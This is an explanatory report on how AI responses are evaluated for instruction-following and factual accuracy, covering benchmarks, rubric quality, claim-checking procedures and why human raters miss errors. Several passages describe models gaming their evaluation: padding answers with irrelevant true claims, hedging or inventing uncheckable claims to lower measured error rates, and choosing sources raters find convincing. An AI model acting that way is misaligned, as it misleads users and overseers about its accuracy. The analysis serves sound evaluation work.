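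MultiChallenge tests only conversations. Some of its tasks require the model to keep following an instruction from the first turn, or to use details the user mentioned in passing. Others require it to revise a document through several versions, or to stay consistent with its earlier responses instead of just agreeing with the user. Models generated the conversations, and people edited them and wrote one yes-or-no question about each conversation's final response, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. A response can therefore pass while breaking an instruction the question doesn't cover.

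At launch in early 2025, the best score in *MultiChallenge* was 41.4%. On Scale Labs' leaderboard in October 2026, GPT 6.1 Sol scored 82.0%, Gemini 4 Argon 78.7% and Muse Spark 75.5%. The margins of error are 4 to 5 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. Scale AI replaced the model grader and revised 54 of the tasks in early 2026 (Gupta and Siegel, 2026, *MultiChallenge Update*), so the rise since launch isn't an exact measure of progress. Still, Gupta and Siegel had wondered in March whether 66% was a soft ceiling for current methods, and the leading score passed that within months.

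Both tests include only cases that models had already failed. Surge's experts kept a prompt only if the model they were talking to got it wrong, and Scale AI kept a conversation only if at least three of six leading models failed. A score of 82% on MultiChallenge therefore doesn't mean that GPT 6.1 Sol mishandles 18% of ordinary conversations. Scale Labs acknowledges that the selection is also slightly unfair to the six models used to choose the conversations.

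### When a model writes the rubric

A failure rate depends on the list of constraints it is measured against, and models now draft many of those lists. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured what is lost when models do this. They took 1,147 pairs of responses from existing collections, each with a human verdict on which response was better. They kept only difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each prompt, two experts independently wrote a rubric without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the two into between 2 and 10 yes-or-no criteria. The experts included implied requirements, such as places to rest on a walking tour for elderly people.

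The researchers then gave two human raters 100 of the pairs and asked them to pick the better response in each using a rubric. The raters were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics, but only 61% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini's own accuracy on the same task fell from 83% with the human-written rubrics to 54% with its own. Since the raters judged the responses well with human-written rubrics, the problem was the quality of Gemini's rubrics. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is roughly 10 points, and the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, where the better response is easier to spot.

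One example of what went wrong is the prompt "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", which gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the response to ask for the rate, while the model-written rubric checked whether the calculation was correct. A response that assumed 3% and calculated the savings passed the model-written rubric, and one that asked for the rate failed it.

Zhang and colleagues analysed five methods of generating rubrics. The best recovered 54% of the human criteria, and across the five methods, between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Missing criteria make a failure rate too low because nobody checks those requirements, and irrelevant criteria make it too high. These errors won't necessarily cancel out.

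Training seems to help. He and colleagues fine-tuned a rubric-writing model on thousands of expert examples and raised its F1 score from 0.64 to 0.79. F1 combines the share of human criteria the model recovered with the share of its own criteria that were valid. The two studies use different rules for matching criteria, so their figures aren't directly comparable. In the meantime, a rater who receives a ready-made rubric can list the prompt's constraints before reading the rubric and report any that it lacks.

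### Which instructions models still break

Adding constraints lowers weak models' scores much more than strong models' scores. LIFT-Bench, by Goldstein and colleagues, has models write documents under as many as 80 constraints, most of them tied to one section. It scores each model by a weighted average over individual constraints. On short documents, GPT-5.5 fell from 0.97 with the fewest constraints to 0.93 with the most, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano fell from 0.71 to 0.47. The share of documents without a single failure must be lower than these averages suggest, for the reasons given earlier.

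Strong models did far worse when every constraint applied to the whole response, even though these prompts contained fewer constraints. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71 and Claude Fable 5 0.65, while the best of the 17 models, Kimi K3, reached about 0.84. The reason isn't obvious, but the scores may partly reflect awkward prompts, since GPT-5 nano also scored 0.71 even though GPT-5.5 easily beat it on the other documents. The software that generated the tasks did not check all of a task's constraints against each other. One sample task requires a section in German that uses the English word "tournament" at least three times.

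Scores also depend on the kind of content. The leading models nearly always got emoji counts and document structure right on LIFT-Bench, but their scores varied more on lists, tables, code and letter case. On code snippets, Kimi K3 scored 0.98 and three other leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.83.

Conversations and system prompts cause more failures than single prompts. On AdvancedIF, GPT-5 fully satisfied 86.9% of the single prompts, 73.9% of the conversations with earlier instructions and 72.8% of those with a system prompt. But the rubrics differ in length, averaging 7.4, 6.1 and 9.8 criteria respectively. Solving the earlier formula for the failure rate per criterion, and assuming that criteria fail independently, gives about 2% for single prompts, 5% for earlier instructions and 3% for system prompts. GPT-5 was therefore most likely to break instructions from earlier in a conversation,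 and system prompts have the lowest score partly because their rubrics are the longest.

Models are particularly weak at editing over several turns. When Gupta and Siegel broke down the MultiChallenge results in March 2026, the best model passed only 57.5% of the tasks that involved revising earlier versions of a text, and the average was about 38.5%. The best score for recalling what the user had said was 82%. Overall scores have risen since then, so the editing scores probably have too.

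AdvancedIF includes prohibitions among its complex instructions, but He and colleagues give one score for that group. The categories in IFBench and LIFT-Bench don't separate prohibitions either. These tests therefore don't show whether models violate prohibitions more often than instructions to do something. A company that needs to know can label the prohibitions in its own rubrics and calculate a constraint-level failure rate for them alone.

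## Checking a response for false or unsupported claims

A rater can list a prompt's constraints before reading any response, but must read the response to find the claims to check. The rater therefore begins by splitting the response into claims and deciding which ones to check. The rater then looks for evidence, labels each claim, grades how serious any error is, and finally gives a verdict on the whole response.

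Suppose a user asks, "Who was Nora Tellwright?" (Both Tellwright and the sources about her are fictional.) The model responds:

> Nora Tellwright was born in Leeds in 1921. She studied chemistry in Manchester and joined Harrow Dye Works in 1943. There she developed a blue dye that did not fade in sunlight, and the company sold it until 1970. She turned down a job in Zurich in 1952. She retired in 1981 and died in 1998.

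### Splitting the response into claims

A claim is one statement that a rater can check on its own. The biography has eight claims if raters count each event as one, and twelve if they also count the dates of Tellwright's birth, her job at Harrow, the sale of the dye and the Zurich offer separately. Either split is reasonable, but a single wrong date is 13% of eight claims and 8% of twelve, so the guidelines need to show raters how finely to split.

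Each claim also has to make sense without the rest of the response, so "The company sold it until 1970" becomes "Harrow Dye Works sold Nora Tellwright's blue dye until 1970". *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) calls this rewriting decontextualization. Raters in its pilot study could switch between the short and full versions of a claim.

The added context can change the verdict. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked what year Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University and answered "In the year 1945". The year is right, but Qabbani graduated from the University of Damascus, so the full claim is false.

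Models now often split responses into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, 13 were unclear without the surrounding text, and the model had missed three claims. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but a rater using such a list should still read the response for missing claims.

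### Choosing which claims to check

Some statements can't be checked. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three professional raters label 1,913 claims from 170 responses to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. About 9% of the claims were "unevaluable", including opinions about what a government should do, hypothetical statements, and remarks by the model about its own limits. Others were vague comparisons, such as the claim that a government spends a "large" amount on scholarships, which would be checkable if the response gave the amount.

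The raters also recorded how each claim related to the question. If the question is "What is the capital of Japan?", "It is Tokyo" is a main claim, "It became the capital in 1869" is a supplementary one, and "Osaka is famous for its food culture" is irrelevant. Of all the claims, 25% were main, 65% were supplementary and 9% were irrelevant.

A model can make a response look more accurate than it is by adding easy, true claims that are irrelevant to the request. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared several ways of training models to be more accurate. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the share of claims supported by evidence by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. One method rewarded any supported claim, and 36% of the biographies written by the resulting model contained irrelevant claims. Raters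 can still label irrelevant claims, since a false one may mislead the user, but the results are easier to interpret if the company reports those claims separately.

Checking every claim takes a long time. Niwa and colleagues' raters spent about three minutes on each claim, even though the researchers had already collected the web pages, so one rater would need 34 minutes to check the average response, which had 11 claims. A company that doesn't have time for this should decide in advance which claims raters will check, such as all the main claims or a random sample. If raters choose for themselves, they will tend to check claims that look suspicious and miss plausible errors, and the error rate won't represent the whole response.

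### Finding evidence before choosing a label

Raters should look for evidence before deciding whether a claim is true, because someone who has already decided may accept the first page that agrees. In the pilot for *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, raters first selected the sentences that gave the strongest evidence for or against a claim, then scored how well the evidence supported it.

Niwa and colleagues gave their raters up to ten web pages per claim. The raters read the pages in a fixed order, stopped once they could decide, and recorded the link, the relevant passage and the date. They could use only what was on the page, could not follow its links, and skipped pages that required a login or payment. These rules make a verdict easy for someone else to check. However, a rater who stops after finding support on the second page will miss a contradiction on the fifth.

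The researchers also restricted the sources to 1,397 web domains, mostly those of public bodies, companies, news organisations and sites that Wikipedia often cites. They left out blogging platforms, where it is often unclear who is responsible for the content, and two fact-checking sites, because raters could have copied a verdict from them. Excluding fact-checking sites makes sense for a test of fact-checking, but a rater who only needs to know whether a claim is true has no reason to avoid a good fact-check.

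A claim may be true when the model writes it and false when a rater checks it a month later. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, for example when a company altered a product or a regulator issued a decision. The guidelines should specify which date's facts raters should check claims against, and for most purposes the date of the response is the fairest.

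### Supported, contradicted or unverifiable

The rater labels each checkable claim "supported" if the evidence shows it is true, "contradicted" if the evidence shows it is false, and "unverifiable" if the evidence does neither. For the Tellwright biography, the rater finds a newspaper obituary, a university's list of graduates and a history of the dye company.

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
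| Born in Leeds in 1921 | Obituary | Supported |
| Studied chemistry in Manchester | List of graduates | Supported |
| Joined Harrow Dye Works in 1943 | Company history gives 1946 | Contradicted |
| Developed a blue dye there that did not fade | Obituary | Supported |
| Company sold the dye until 1970 | Company history | Supported |
| Turned down a job in Zurich in 1952 | None found | Unverifiable |
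| Retired in 1981 | Obituary | Supported |
| Died in 1998 | Obituary | Supported |

Unverifiable claims are often plausible details that few sources would mention. One example in Niwa and colleagues' guidelines is the claim that Ohtani was born at 21:03 on 5 July 1994.

It can be hard to tell a contradicted claim from an unverifiable one. *ANAH*, a set of about 4,300 older model responses with a label for each sentence, includes an answer that credits the Persian mathematician Omar Khayyam with a book called "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle". The label is "contradictory" because the reference text names three other works. But the text introduces them with "His surviving mathematical works include", so he may have written others. A strict rater would call the claim unverifiable. A contradiction requires evidence that can't be true if the claim is true, such as the company history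 that gives a different year for Tellwright's arrival.

Claims that something did not happen need their own rule, because few pages report that an agency made no announcement. Niwa and colleagues' raters labelled such a claim as supported if none of the pages mentioned the event, and noted that they had found no trace of it. This rule is sensible for a major public announcement, which would have left traces, but poor for a claim like "Tellwright never visited Zurich", because a visit might go unrecorded.

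Raters who search separately may also find different things. When only some of the three raters found evidence, Niwa and colleagues kept the verdict backed by evidence, even if the other two raters had labelled the claim unverifiable. They used a majority vote only when one rater's evidence supported the claim and another's contradicted it. The reasoning is that failing to find a page is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. But under this rule, one rater who misreads a page can overrule two careful raters.

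### Counting unverifiable claims

An error rate depends heavily on how the company counts unverifiable claims. The table shows the error rate, as a share of claims, under three possible rules for the Tellwright biography and for the claims that Niwa and colleagues collected, leaving out the unevaluable ones.

| Unverifiable claims | Tellwright biography | Niwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 25% (2 of 8) | 47% (809 of 1,738) |
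| Count as right | 13% (1 of 8) | 14% (250 of 1,738) |
| Leave out | 14% (1 of 7) | 21% (250 of 1,179) |

The responses came from 2023 and 2024 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these figures don't describe current models. The gap between 14% and 47% comes entirely from the counting rule.

Counting unverifiable claims as wrong fits any definition of hallucination that includes unsupported statements. But it also penalises a model for true but obscure claims, and it makes the measured hallucination rate depend on how hard the raters searched. In the Japanese study, raters had at least one page to read for nearly all the claims, but the pages came from a single search per claim and excluded PDF files. More searching would probably have settled some of the 559 unverifiable claims.

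Counting uncheckable claims as correct is the hardest rule to defend, because a model could lower its error rate by inventing more of them. Excluding them is less of a problem, but a model that invented ten uncheckable stories would still have the same error rate as one that invented none. The best solution is to publish the number of claims with each label, so readers can apply whichever rule suits their purpose.

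### Grading severity and judging the whole response

A simple way to measure an error's severity is by how important the claim is to the question, since an error in the answer itself usually matters more than one in a side remark. Of the 250 contradicted claims in the Japanese study, 70 were main claims and 172 were supplementary. Excluding unverifiable claims, 22% of the claims in each group were false, so supplementary errors were more numerous only because the responses contained more supplementary claims.

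This measure works best for narrow questions. "Who was Nora Tellwright?" is so broad that almost anything about her life is part of the answer, and most raters would call a three-year error in a job date minor. If the user had asked when she joined Harrow, the same error would make the response useless. Raters also need to consider the consequences of an error, because a wrong dose in a side remark about a medicine can do more harm than a wrong main claim about a film.

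To judge the whole response, the rater has to combine the labels, and published guidelines give incompatible rules for doing so. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif et al., 2026), experts labeled 4,000 Arabic responses, and a response counted as hallucinated if it contained even one false or unsupported claim. One question asked which surah, or chapter, of the Qur'an has two places for prostration. The model correctly named Surah al-Hajj but gave the verses as 18 and 29 instead of 18 and 77, so the response counted as hallucinated.

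In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) used the opposite rule for responses to 827 Arabic questions. If the main answer was right but a detail was wrong, raters labelled the response "no hallucination" and recorded the wrong passage separately. The Tellwright biography would probably count as hallucinated under the *HalluTruthQA-4K* rule but not under the *HalluScore* rule. Apple's truthfulness scale has a middle grade for this case, "Partially Truthful". A company that keeps the labels for individual claims can apply any of these rules later, and it will need those labels to report a rate per claim as well as per response.

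### Checking against a supplied document

The search is much easier when the rater only has to check a response against a document the user supplied. A rater can read a whole obituary and be sure it doesn't mention Zurich, but can't be sure that no web page does.

Suppose the prompt had been "Using only the attached obituary, write a short biography of Nora Tellwright." The obituary covers her birth, the dye, her retirement and her death. The other four claims, including the two that the rater confirmed elsewhere, would be closed-domain hallucinations, and the error rate would be 50%. A claim that repeats a mistake in the obituary counts as supported, and the rater can only note the mistake in the justification.

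For each sentence of a response, the raters for *ANAH* identified the relevant passage in a reference text, labelled the sentence as correct, contradictory, unverifiable or containing no facts, and wrote a correction if the sentence needed one. Writing the correction is a useful test, because a rater who can't say what the text should have been may not have found a real error. The full procedure typically took a person 20 minutes per response, so GPT-4 drafted the labels for people to check and correct.

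### Checking cited sources

When a response cites a source, the rater has to check that the source exists and that it says what the response claims. Suppose the biography had cited Tellwright's 1985 memoir, *Fast Colours*, for the story about Zurich. The rater should search for the title and author in a library catalogue rather than rely on a link, since a link to a real book may be broken. If no catalogue lists the memoir, the model probably invented it. If the book exists, the rater has to find the passage. It might say only that Tellwright visited Zurich, which wouldn't support the story.

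Bekhouche and colleagues have separate categories for these errors. A "fabricated source" doesn't exist or can't be confirmed. In a "citation mismatch", the response links a claim to the wrong book or verse, and in a "wrong source attribution", it credits a statement to someone who doesn't support it. If a response gives a wrong reference for one quotation and invents another, raters record two errors. The distinction helps developers because the remedies differ. A model with access to a library catalogue might stop inventing books but still misreport what real ones contain.

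The rater should judge the citation separately from the claim, because a true statement can have an invented source, and a false statement can be quoted accurately from a real one. If the rater can't open the source because of a paywall, the citation is unchecked, not failed. Guidelines should provide a label for unchecked citations so that raters don't have to guess.

### Marking sentences and words

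Raters can judge the whole response, each sentence or particular words. Sentence-level marking is quick to explain, but a sentence often contains more than one claim. Another sentence in the answer about Khayyam credits him with work on the theory of numbers and with helping to develop the decimal system. The reference text supports the first claim but doesn't mention the decimal system. The whole sentence is labeled "unverifiable", and only the correction, which removes the mention of the decimal system, shows which claim was unsupported.

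Sentence labels show where errors occur. In the English responses in *ANAH*, a sentence had a 59% chance of containing a hallucination if an earlier sentence contained one, and a 15% chance if none did. The researchers concluded that hallucinations accumulate as a response goes on. However, the data combined responses from GPT-3.5, which had the reference text, with responses from an early version of InternLM-7B, which did not. About 9% of GPT-3.5's English sentences were hallucinated, compared with 57% of InternLM's. An early error therefore makes it more likely that InternLM wrote the response, which could account for much of the gap.

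Word-level marking is more exact. Niwa and colleagues' raters marked the smallest part of a false claim that had to change to make the claim true, such as "1943" in the Tellwright biography. Bekhouche and colleagues' experts marked errors to the exact character, including enough text to identify the error and leaving out anything correct. In the example about prostration, they marked only "29". The median marked error was six words long, and 22% of the hallucinated responses contained more than one error, which a single label for the whole response would not have shown.

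Raters can't mark some failures on specific words. If a response leaves out a warning that changes the meaning of everything else, no particular phrase is false, so raters need a separate place to report the omission. Bekhouche and colleagues' experts marked the entire response when it was nonsensical or irrelevant.

Marking can go down to single tokens, but this would be tedious for people, so models usually do it. In Min, Pang and colleagues' *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), several models picked out faulty passages in solutions to mathematics problems, and software turned their choices into a score between 0 and 1 for each token. Human raters then scored the quality of the marking at 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics.

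### Wrong answers that express doubt

Guidelines also differ on whether a wrong answer is a hallucination if the model says it is unsure. The guidelines for the *HalluScore* data define a hallucination as an unsupported or invented claim that the response presents as fact, so they count a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty as an error but not a hallucination. HalluScoring 2026, a competition in which 13 teams built software to detect hallucinations in Arabic responses, used this data and the data from *HalluTruthQA-4K*.

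If a model says, "I'm not certain, but Tellwright may have joined Harrow in 1943", Alansari and Luqman's raters would label the response "no hallucination", as they would a simple "I don't know". But a response that uses a phrase such as "many people believe" counts as a hallucination, presumably because it passes on a misconception without saying that it is false. Raters who applied this rule literally would also fail a response that mentions a popular belief to correct it, so they would have to use some judgement.

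The guidelines for the *HalluTruthQA-4K* data count a response as hallucinated if it contains at least one incorrect, invented, unsupported or misleading claim. They make no exception for claims expressed with doubt, so a rater who followed them literally would mark the cautious sentence about Tellwright as a hallucination.

A rule that ignores expressions of doubt gives a model no credit for warning the user to check. But a user who needs the year still receives the wrong one, and if doubt excused errors, a model could avoid being marked as hallucinating by sounding unsure about everything. InstructGPT's hedging on simple questions may have come from a similar incentive. Raters can avoid choosing between the two rules by recording separately whether a claim is false and whether the response expressed doubt about it. The doubt should concern that particular claim, because a general reminder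 to check important facts doesn't tell the user which fact is wrong.

Raters can apply either definition consistently. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was at least 0.94 for the *HalluScore* labels and 0.92 for *HalluTruthQA-4K*. But consistent labels from two sets of guidelines can still contradict each other. One of the competition's two tasks combined both datasets for training and tested systems only on *HalluScore*. On unseen questions, the winning system's score fell from 94 in development to 77 in the final test, on a scale where 50 is chance. Alansari and colleagues attribute such drops to harder questions. The datasets' different rules for hedged and partly wrong answers may also have contributed.

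### How 64 studies defined hallucination

Many published studies don't explain their rules well enough for a reader to know how they would treat such cases. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) examined 64 human evaluations of hallucination from leading language-technology conferences and journals. Five gave no definition, and 11 didn't make clear what raters checked the responses against. Most compared the response with a source text, and only seven papers used outside knowledge, partly because nearly half of the evaluations concerned summaries. The definitions were generally vague about whether a claim had to be contradicted or merely unverifiable to count as a hallucination. Raters in one study had to give a response with a single mistake the same score as complete gibberish.

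The studies also differed in how raters recorded their judgments. Raters sorted responses or errors into categories in 28 evaluations, used a rating scale in 14 and marked particular passages in 12. A share of responses, an average rating and a count of marked passages can't be compared directly, even when the definitions match.

Of the 64 evaluations, 18 provided no guidelines. Only 25 included the instructions to raters, and only six gave examples. About a third described any quality control, such as a pilot study or training for raters. Only eight reported all ten details that Schmidtová and colleagues looked for, which also included the raters' identity and pay. Some raters may have received good instructions that the researchers never published. But the survey favoured papers that mentioned hallucination and human evaluation most often, so reporting in the wider field could be worse.

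Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that researchers state what raters check a response against, whether unverifiable claims count as hallucinations or only contradicted ones do, and how finely they divide errors into types. They also recommend including concrete examples and testing any new definition on raters before the main study.

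## Why raters miss errors

A rater can understand the guidelines perfectly and still pass a response that contains a false claim. The usual causes are a short deadline, an unfamiliar subject, poor evidence and a confident tone in the response. These causes make each other worse. For example, a rater with no medical training who has ten minutes to check a drug dose can judge the answer by little except how it reads.

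### Too little time

Much of the public evidence about deadlines comes from people who rate Google's products, whom Google finds through suppliers such as GlobalLogic. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a September 2025 Guardian article for which Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. One said that the timer for each of her tasks shrank from 30 minutes to 15 about six months after she started. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate around 500 words per response, and sometimes more. Another rater, Rachael Sawyer, had 10 minutes per task and dozens of tasks a day. Managers first told Rebecca Jackson-Artis, also a rater, to put quality before quantity, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

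Fifteen minutes isn't enough to check 500 words properly. Reading them takes about two minutes. If the response contains 25 checkable claims, or one for every 20 words, which is less dense than the Tellwright biography, the remaining 13 minutes allow 31 seconds per claim. The professional raters in Niwa and colleagues' Japanese study needed about three minutes per claim, even with the web pages already collected. At that pace, the GlobalLogic rater could check four of the 25 claims. If one claim is false and she picks four at random, she has a 16% chance of checking it; with three false claims, her chance of checking at least one is 42%. Picking claims that look suspicious would improve these odds, though not for plausible errors. Another worker described tasks with two responses to compare, which would halve the time for each.

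Deadlines vary a good deal between projects. Google's contractors could have as little as three minutes to audit an answer, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in OSNews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans*. A rater on the Outlier platform told Nieman Lab that she mostly worked in 30-minute blocks, scoring real, anonymised chats against a rubric. On the Mercor project in the 凤凰网 feature, each task took several hours, but most of that time was spent on writing, which other people then reviewed.

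AWU-CWA, a union, and TechEquity, a non-profit, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt that it often wasn't long enough to do the task accurately. They recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so dissatisfied workers were probably more likely to respond. The sample also included content moderators and people who rate search results. Neither the survey nor the interviews compared how many errors raters missed before and after a deadline changed. No one can carefully check 25 claims in 13 minutes, and this arithmetic is better evidence than the workers' complaints.

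Pressure and boredom also lead raters to take shortcuts. *AI Contractors Shouldn't Use AI to Evaluate AI Model, Says AI Company* (Dellinger, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI had dismissed a handful of contractors. They were supposed to check ChatGPT's responses for accuracy, but had given the task to an AI because it was easier. This does more harm than an ordinary careless verdict, because the second model may make the same mistake as the first, and the company would record its approval as an independent human check.

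Insecure work has a similar effect because it gives people a reason to carry on when they are tired. The former marketing writer in the 凤凰网 feature lost her first Mercor project without warning a few days after she started. Early one Sunday evening, the company offered her another, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She accepted and rated chatbot conversations until she had to sleep.

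### Subjects the rater doesn't know

Extra time helps less if the rater can't follow the subject. GlobalLogic used to tell raters to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as in coding or mathematics. Lambert and LAION gave their raters similar instructions. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that GlobalLogic's rule had changed. According to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), the new guidelines told raters to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge", but to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked expertise. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* describes concern that Gemini, Google's chatbot, might become more likely to give users wrong information on sensitive subjects such as healthcare.

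Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style, format and other matters. It said their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. It gave The Guardian a similar answer in 2025.

The first point is fair, since a rater who knows no chemistry can still see that a response ignored a request for a table. The second, if correct, means that bad ratings affect only the measurement. But measuring accuracy depends on correct truthfulness verdicts, and the new rule can make those verdicts too favourable. Suppose 20 of 100 responses contain a false claim. Raters understand 60 of the responses and catch all 12 errors in them. They can't follow the other 40, notice nothing wrong and pass them with a note. The company would measure an error rate of 12%. If it used the notes to exclude those 40 responses, it would get 12 out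 of 60, or 20%, which is correct in this example. In practice even that figure may be too low, because models may make more mistakes on the excluded specialised prompts.

A note is useful only if the people who calculate the rate read it. It would be safer to give raters a "not checked" label for truthfulness and let them score style and format as usual.

The accounts in The Guardian suggest that raters often receive prompts outside their expertise. GlobalLogic divides its workers into generalist raters, who start at $16 an hour, and "super raters", who start at $21 and include small groups with specialised knowledge. One super rater said he received several questions a day that he wasn't qualified to handle. He had recently had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, and knew nothing about either. Jackson-Artis, who had less than a week of training, had to enter details of chemotherapy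 options for bladder cancer. An earlier Bloomberg report described contractors assessing answers about medication doses and state laws without specific expertise.

In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Those tasks could have involved unfamiliar subjects, unfamiliar rules or both, so the figure doesn't show how often raters judge topics they don't understand.

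A second rater may know what the first one doesn't. GlobalLogic gave the same cases to other raters and held meetings to settle disagreements, but one worker said that the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answers. Casilli told The Guardian that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway such a group. A quiet rater who knows that a dose is wrong could give in to a confident one who doesn't. A company can limit the damage by keeping raters' verdicts from before the meeting, which also lets it check who changed their answers and whether the new answers were better.

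The lawyers, bankers and programmers whom companies now recruit as raters should miss fewer errors in their own fields, but ordinary prompts cover more than one field. A question about whether to sell a flat before moving abroad may involve tax law, immigration rules and mortgage arithmetic, and a rater could be an expert on one of these and no better than anyone else on the others.

### What the rater can look up

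A rater without sources can check a response only against the prompt, common knowledge and the response itself. The rater can redo a calculation, notice that two paragraphs disagree, or compare a summary with the text the user supplied. For most other claims about the world, the rater can only judge whether they seem likely, and language models are good at producing likely statements. The biography of Nora Tellwright, for example, gives 1943 instead of 1946 as the year she joined Harrow Dye Works, and a rater can't spot that error without the company history. Anyone could spot the mistake if the biography gave 1913, which is eight years before her birth.

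Web search lets raters catch many more errors, including the wrong date in the biography. But it takes time, and several web pages may have copied the same mistake. Some claims aren't on the web at all. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people read real ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models, and that these conversations can include sensitive personal information. If a user asks whether their employer broke their contract, a rater can look up employment law but not what happened at the user's office. Pasting the user's details into a search engine would expose those details further.

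Third, the model can supply the evidence. The best-known early example is WebGPT, which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2021. They trained versions of GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser to answer open-ended questions, most of them from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model could search, follow links and save passages as references. It then wrote an answer citing those passages, which raters saw beside the answer.

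Nakano and colleagues wanted raters to judge accuracy without doing independent research, which they considered difficult and subjective. Raters could check whether the quoted passage supported a claim instead of finding out whether the claim was true. Two people are more likely to agree about whether a passage supports a claim, and checking this takes less time. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred the best model's answers to those written by people using the same browser.

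However, a claim can be grounded in the passages on the screen and still be false. Suppose the response says that Tellwright joined Harrow in 1943 and quotes a local newspaper that gives the same year. The quotation is real and supports the claim, so the rater passes it. The rater can't know that the model left out the company history, which gives 1946. Nakano and colleagues noted that training on such ratings gives the model an incentive to pick sources that raters will find convincing, even when those sources don't represent the evidence fairly. The problem is worst on disputed questions, where a model can find a respectable page for almost any answer.

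References can also persuade people who don't open them. AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked chatbots for ten scientific references at a time. The median completeness score was 40%, and none of the 25 attempts produced a fully accurate list. The errors included wrong authors, broken links and papers that don't exist. A lay reader who sees a neat list of citations has little reason to doubt the text above it, and a rater who is short of time is in much the same position. WebGPT avoided invented references because software copied the passages from real pages, but a chatbot that writes its references from memory lacks that safeguard.

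Raters can reasonably use the model's evidence to save time, but not as their only check. After checking the citations, a rater can run a separate search on the most important claims, preferably one that could turn up evidence against them. For the date in the biography, a search for "Harrow Dye Works history" is better than one for "Tellwright 1943", which will mostly find pages that repeat the year.

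### Confident wording

Raters also judge truth partly by tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) tested this by having models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some responses, a hidden instruction told the model to sound either cautious and unfamiliar with the topic or authoritative and persuasive. Prolific crowdworkers marked factual and other errors in each response, and a different group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. The experiment also varied the complexity of the language, and covered 1,500 responses and 7,200 sets of ratings.

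A change of tone might also change how many errors a response really contains, so the researchers annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rates. The table shows how far the crowdworkers' rate of factual errors fell below the researchers' rate, excluding responses where the model refused to answer.

| Tone of the response | Crowdworkers' undercount of factual errors |
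|---|---|
| Cautious | 5.3 percentage points |
| No instruction about tone | 16.2 percentage points |
| Assertive | 22.3 percentage points |

For every 100 assertive responses, the researchers found factual errors in about 22 more than the crowdworkers did. Tone had a similar effect when a response misrepresented information from the prompt, although a rater could catch that kind of error just by rereading the prompt.

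The low figure for cautious responses must partly reflect raters finding errors that weren't there, or at least being readier to suspect them. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in these responses than in the ones with no instruction about tone, probably because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. Raters who trust confident responses too much also seem to be too suspicious of cautious ones, which penalises a model for being honest about what it doesn't know.

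An experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests how raters come to miss errors. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly scored it below the other response in more than 97% of cases, so they were paying attention. But they also marked these mismatched responses as less factual and more self-contradictory, although the mismatch had no bearing on either, and the instructions told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters quickly form an overall impression of a response and then find faults to match. If so, a confident tone would lead raters to find fewer errors by improving that impression.

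Overall scores reflected factual errors even less. In that experiment, which covered 900 responses, refusals lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In the experiment on tone, assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation alone doesn't show whether an assertive tone raised the scores, since better responses may also sound more assertive.

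These raters were crowdworkers judging models from 2023 or earlier, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B. The reference verdicts came from researchers who already suspected tone would matter. Professional raters with better training may miss fewer errors. Hosking and colleagues expected precise instructions, several examples and a knowledgeable group of raters to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

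More recent experiments with ordinary users had similar results. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 participants thought they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each chose a prompt from a list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. Those who received the more conversational version found it more credible, even when the claims were absurd, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

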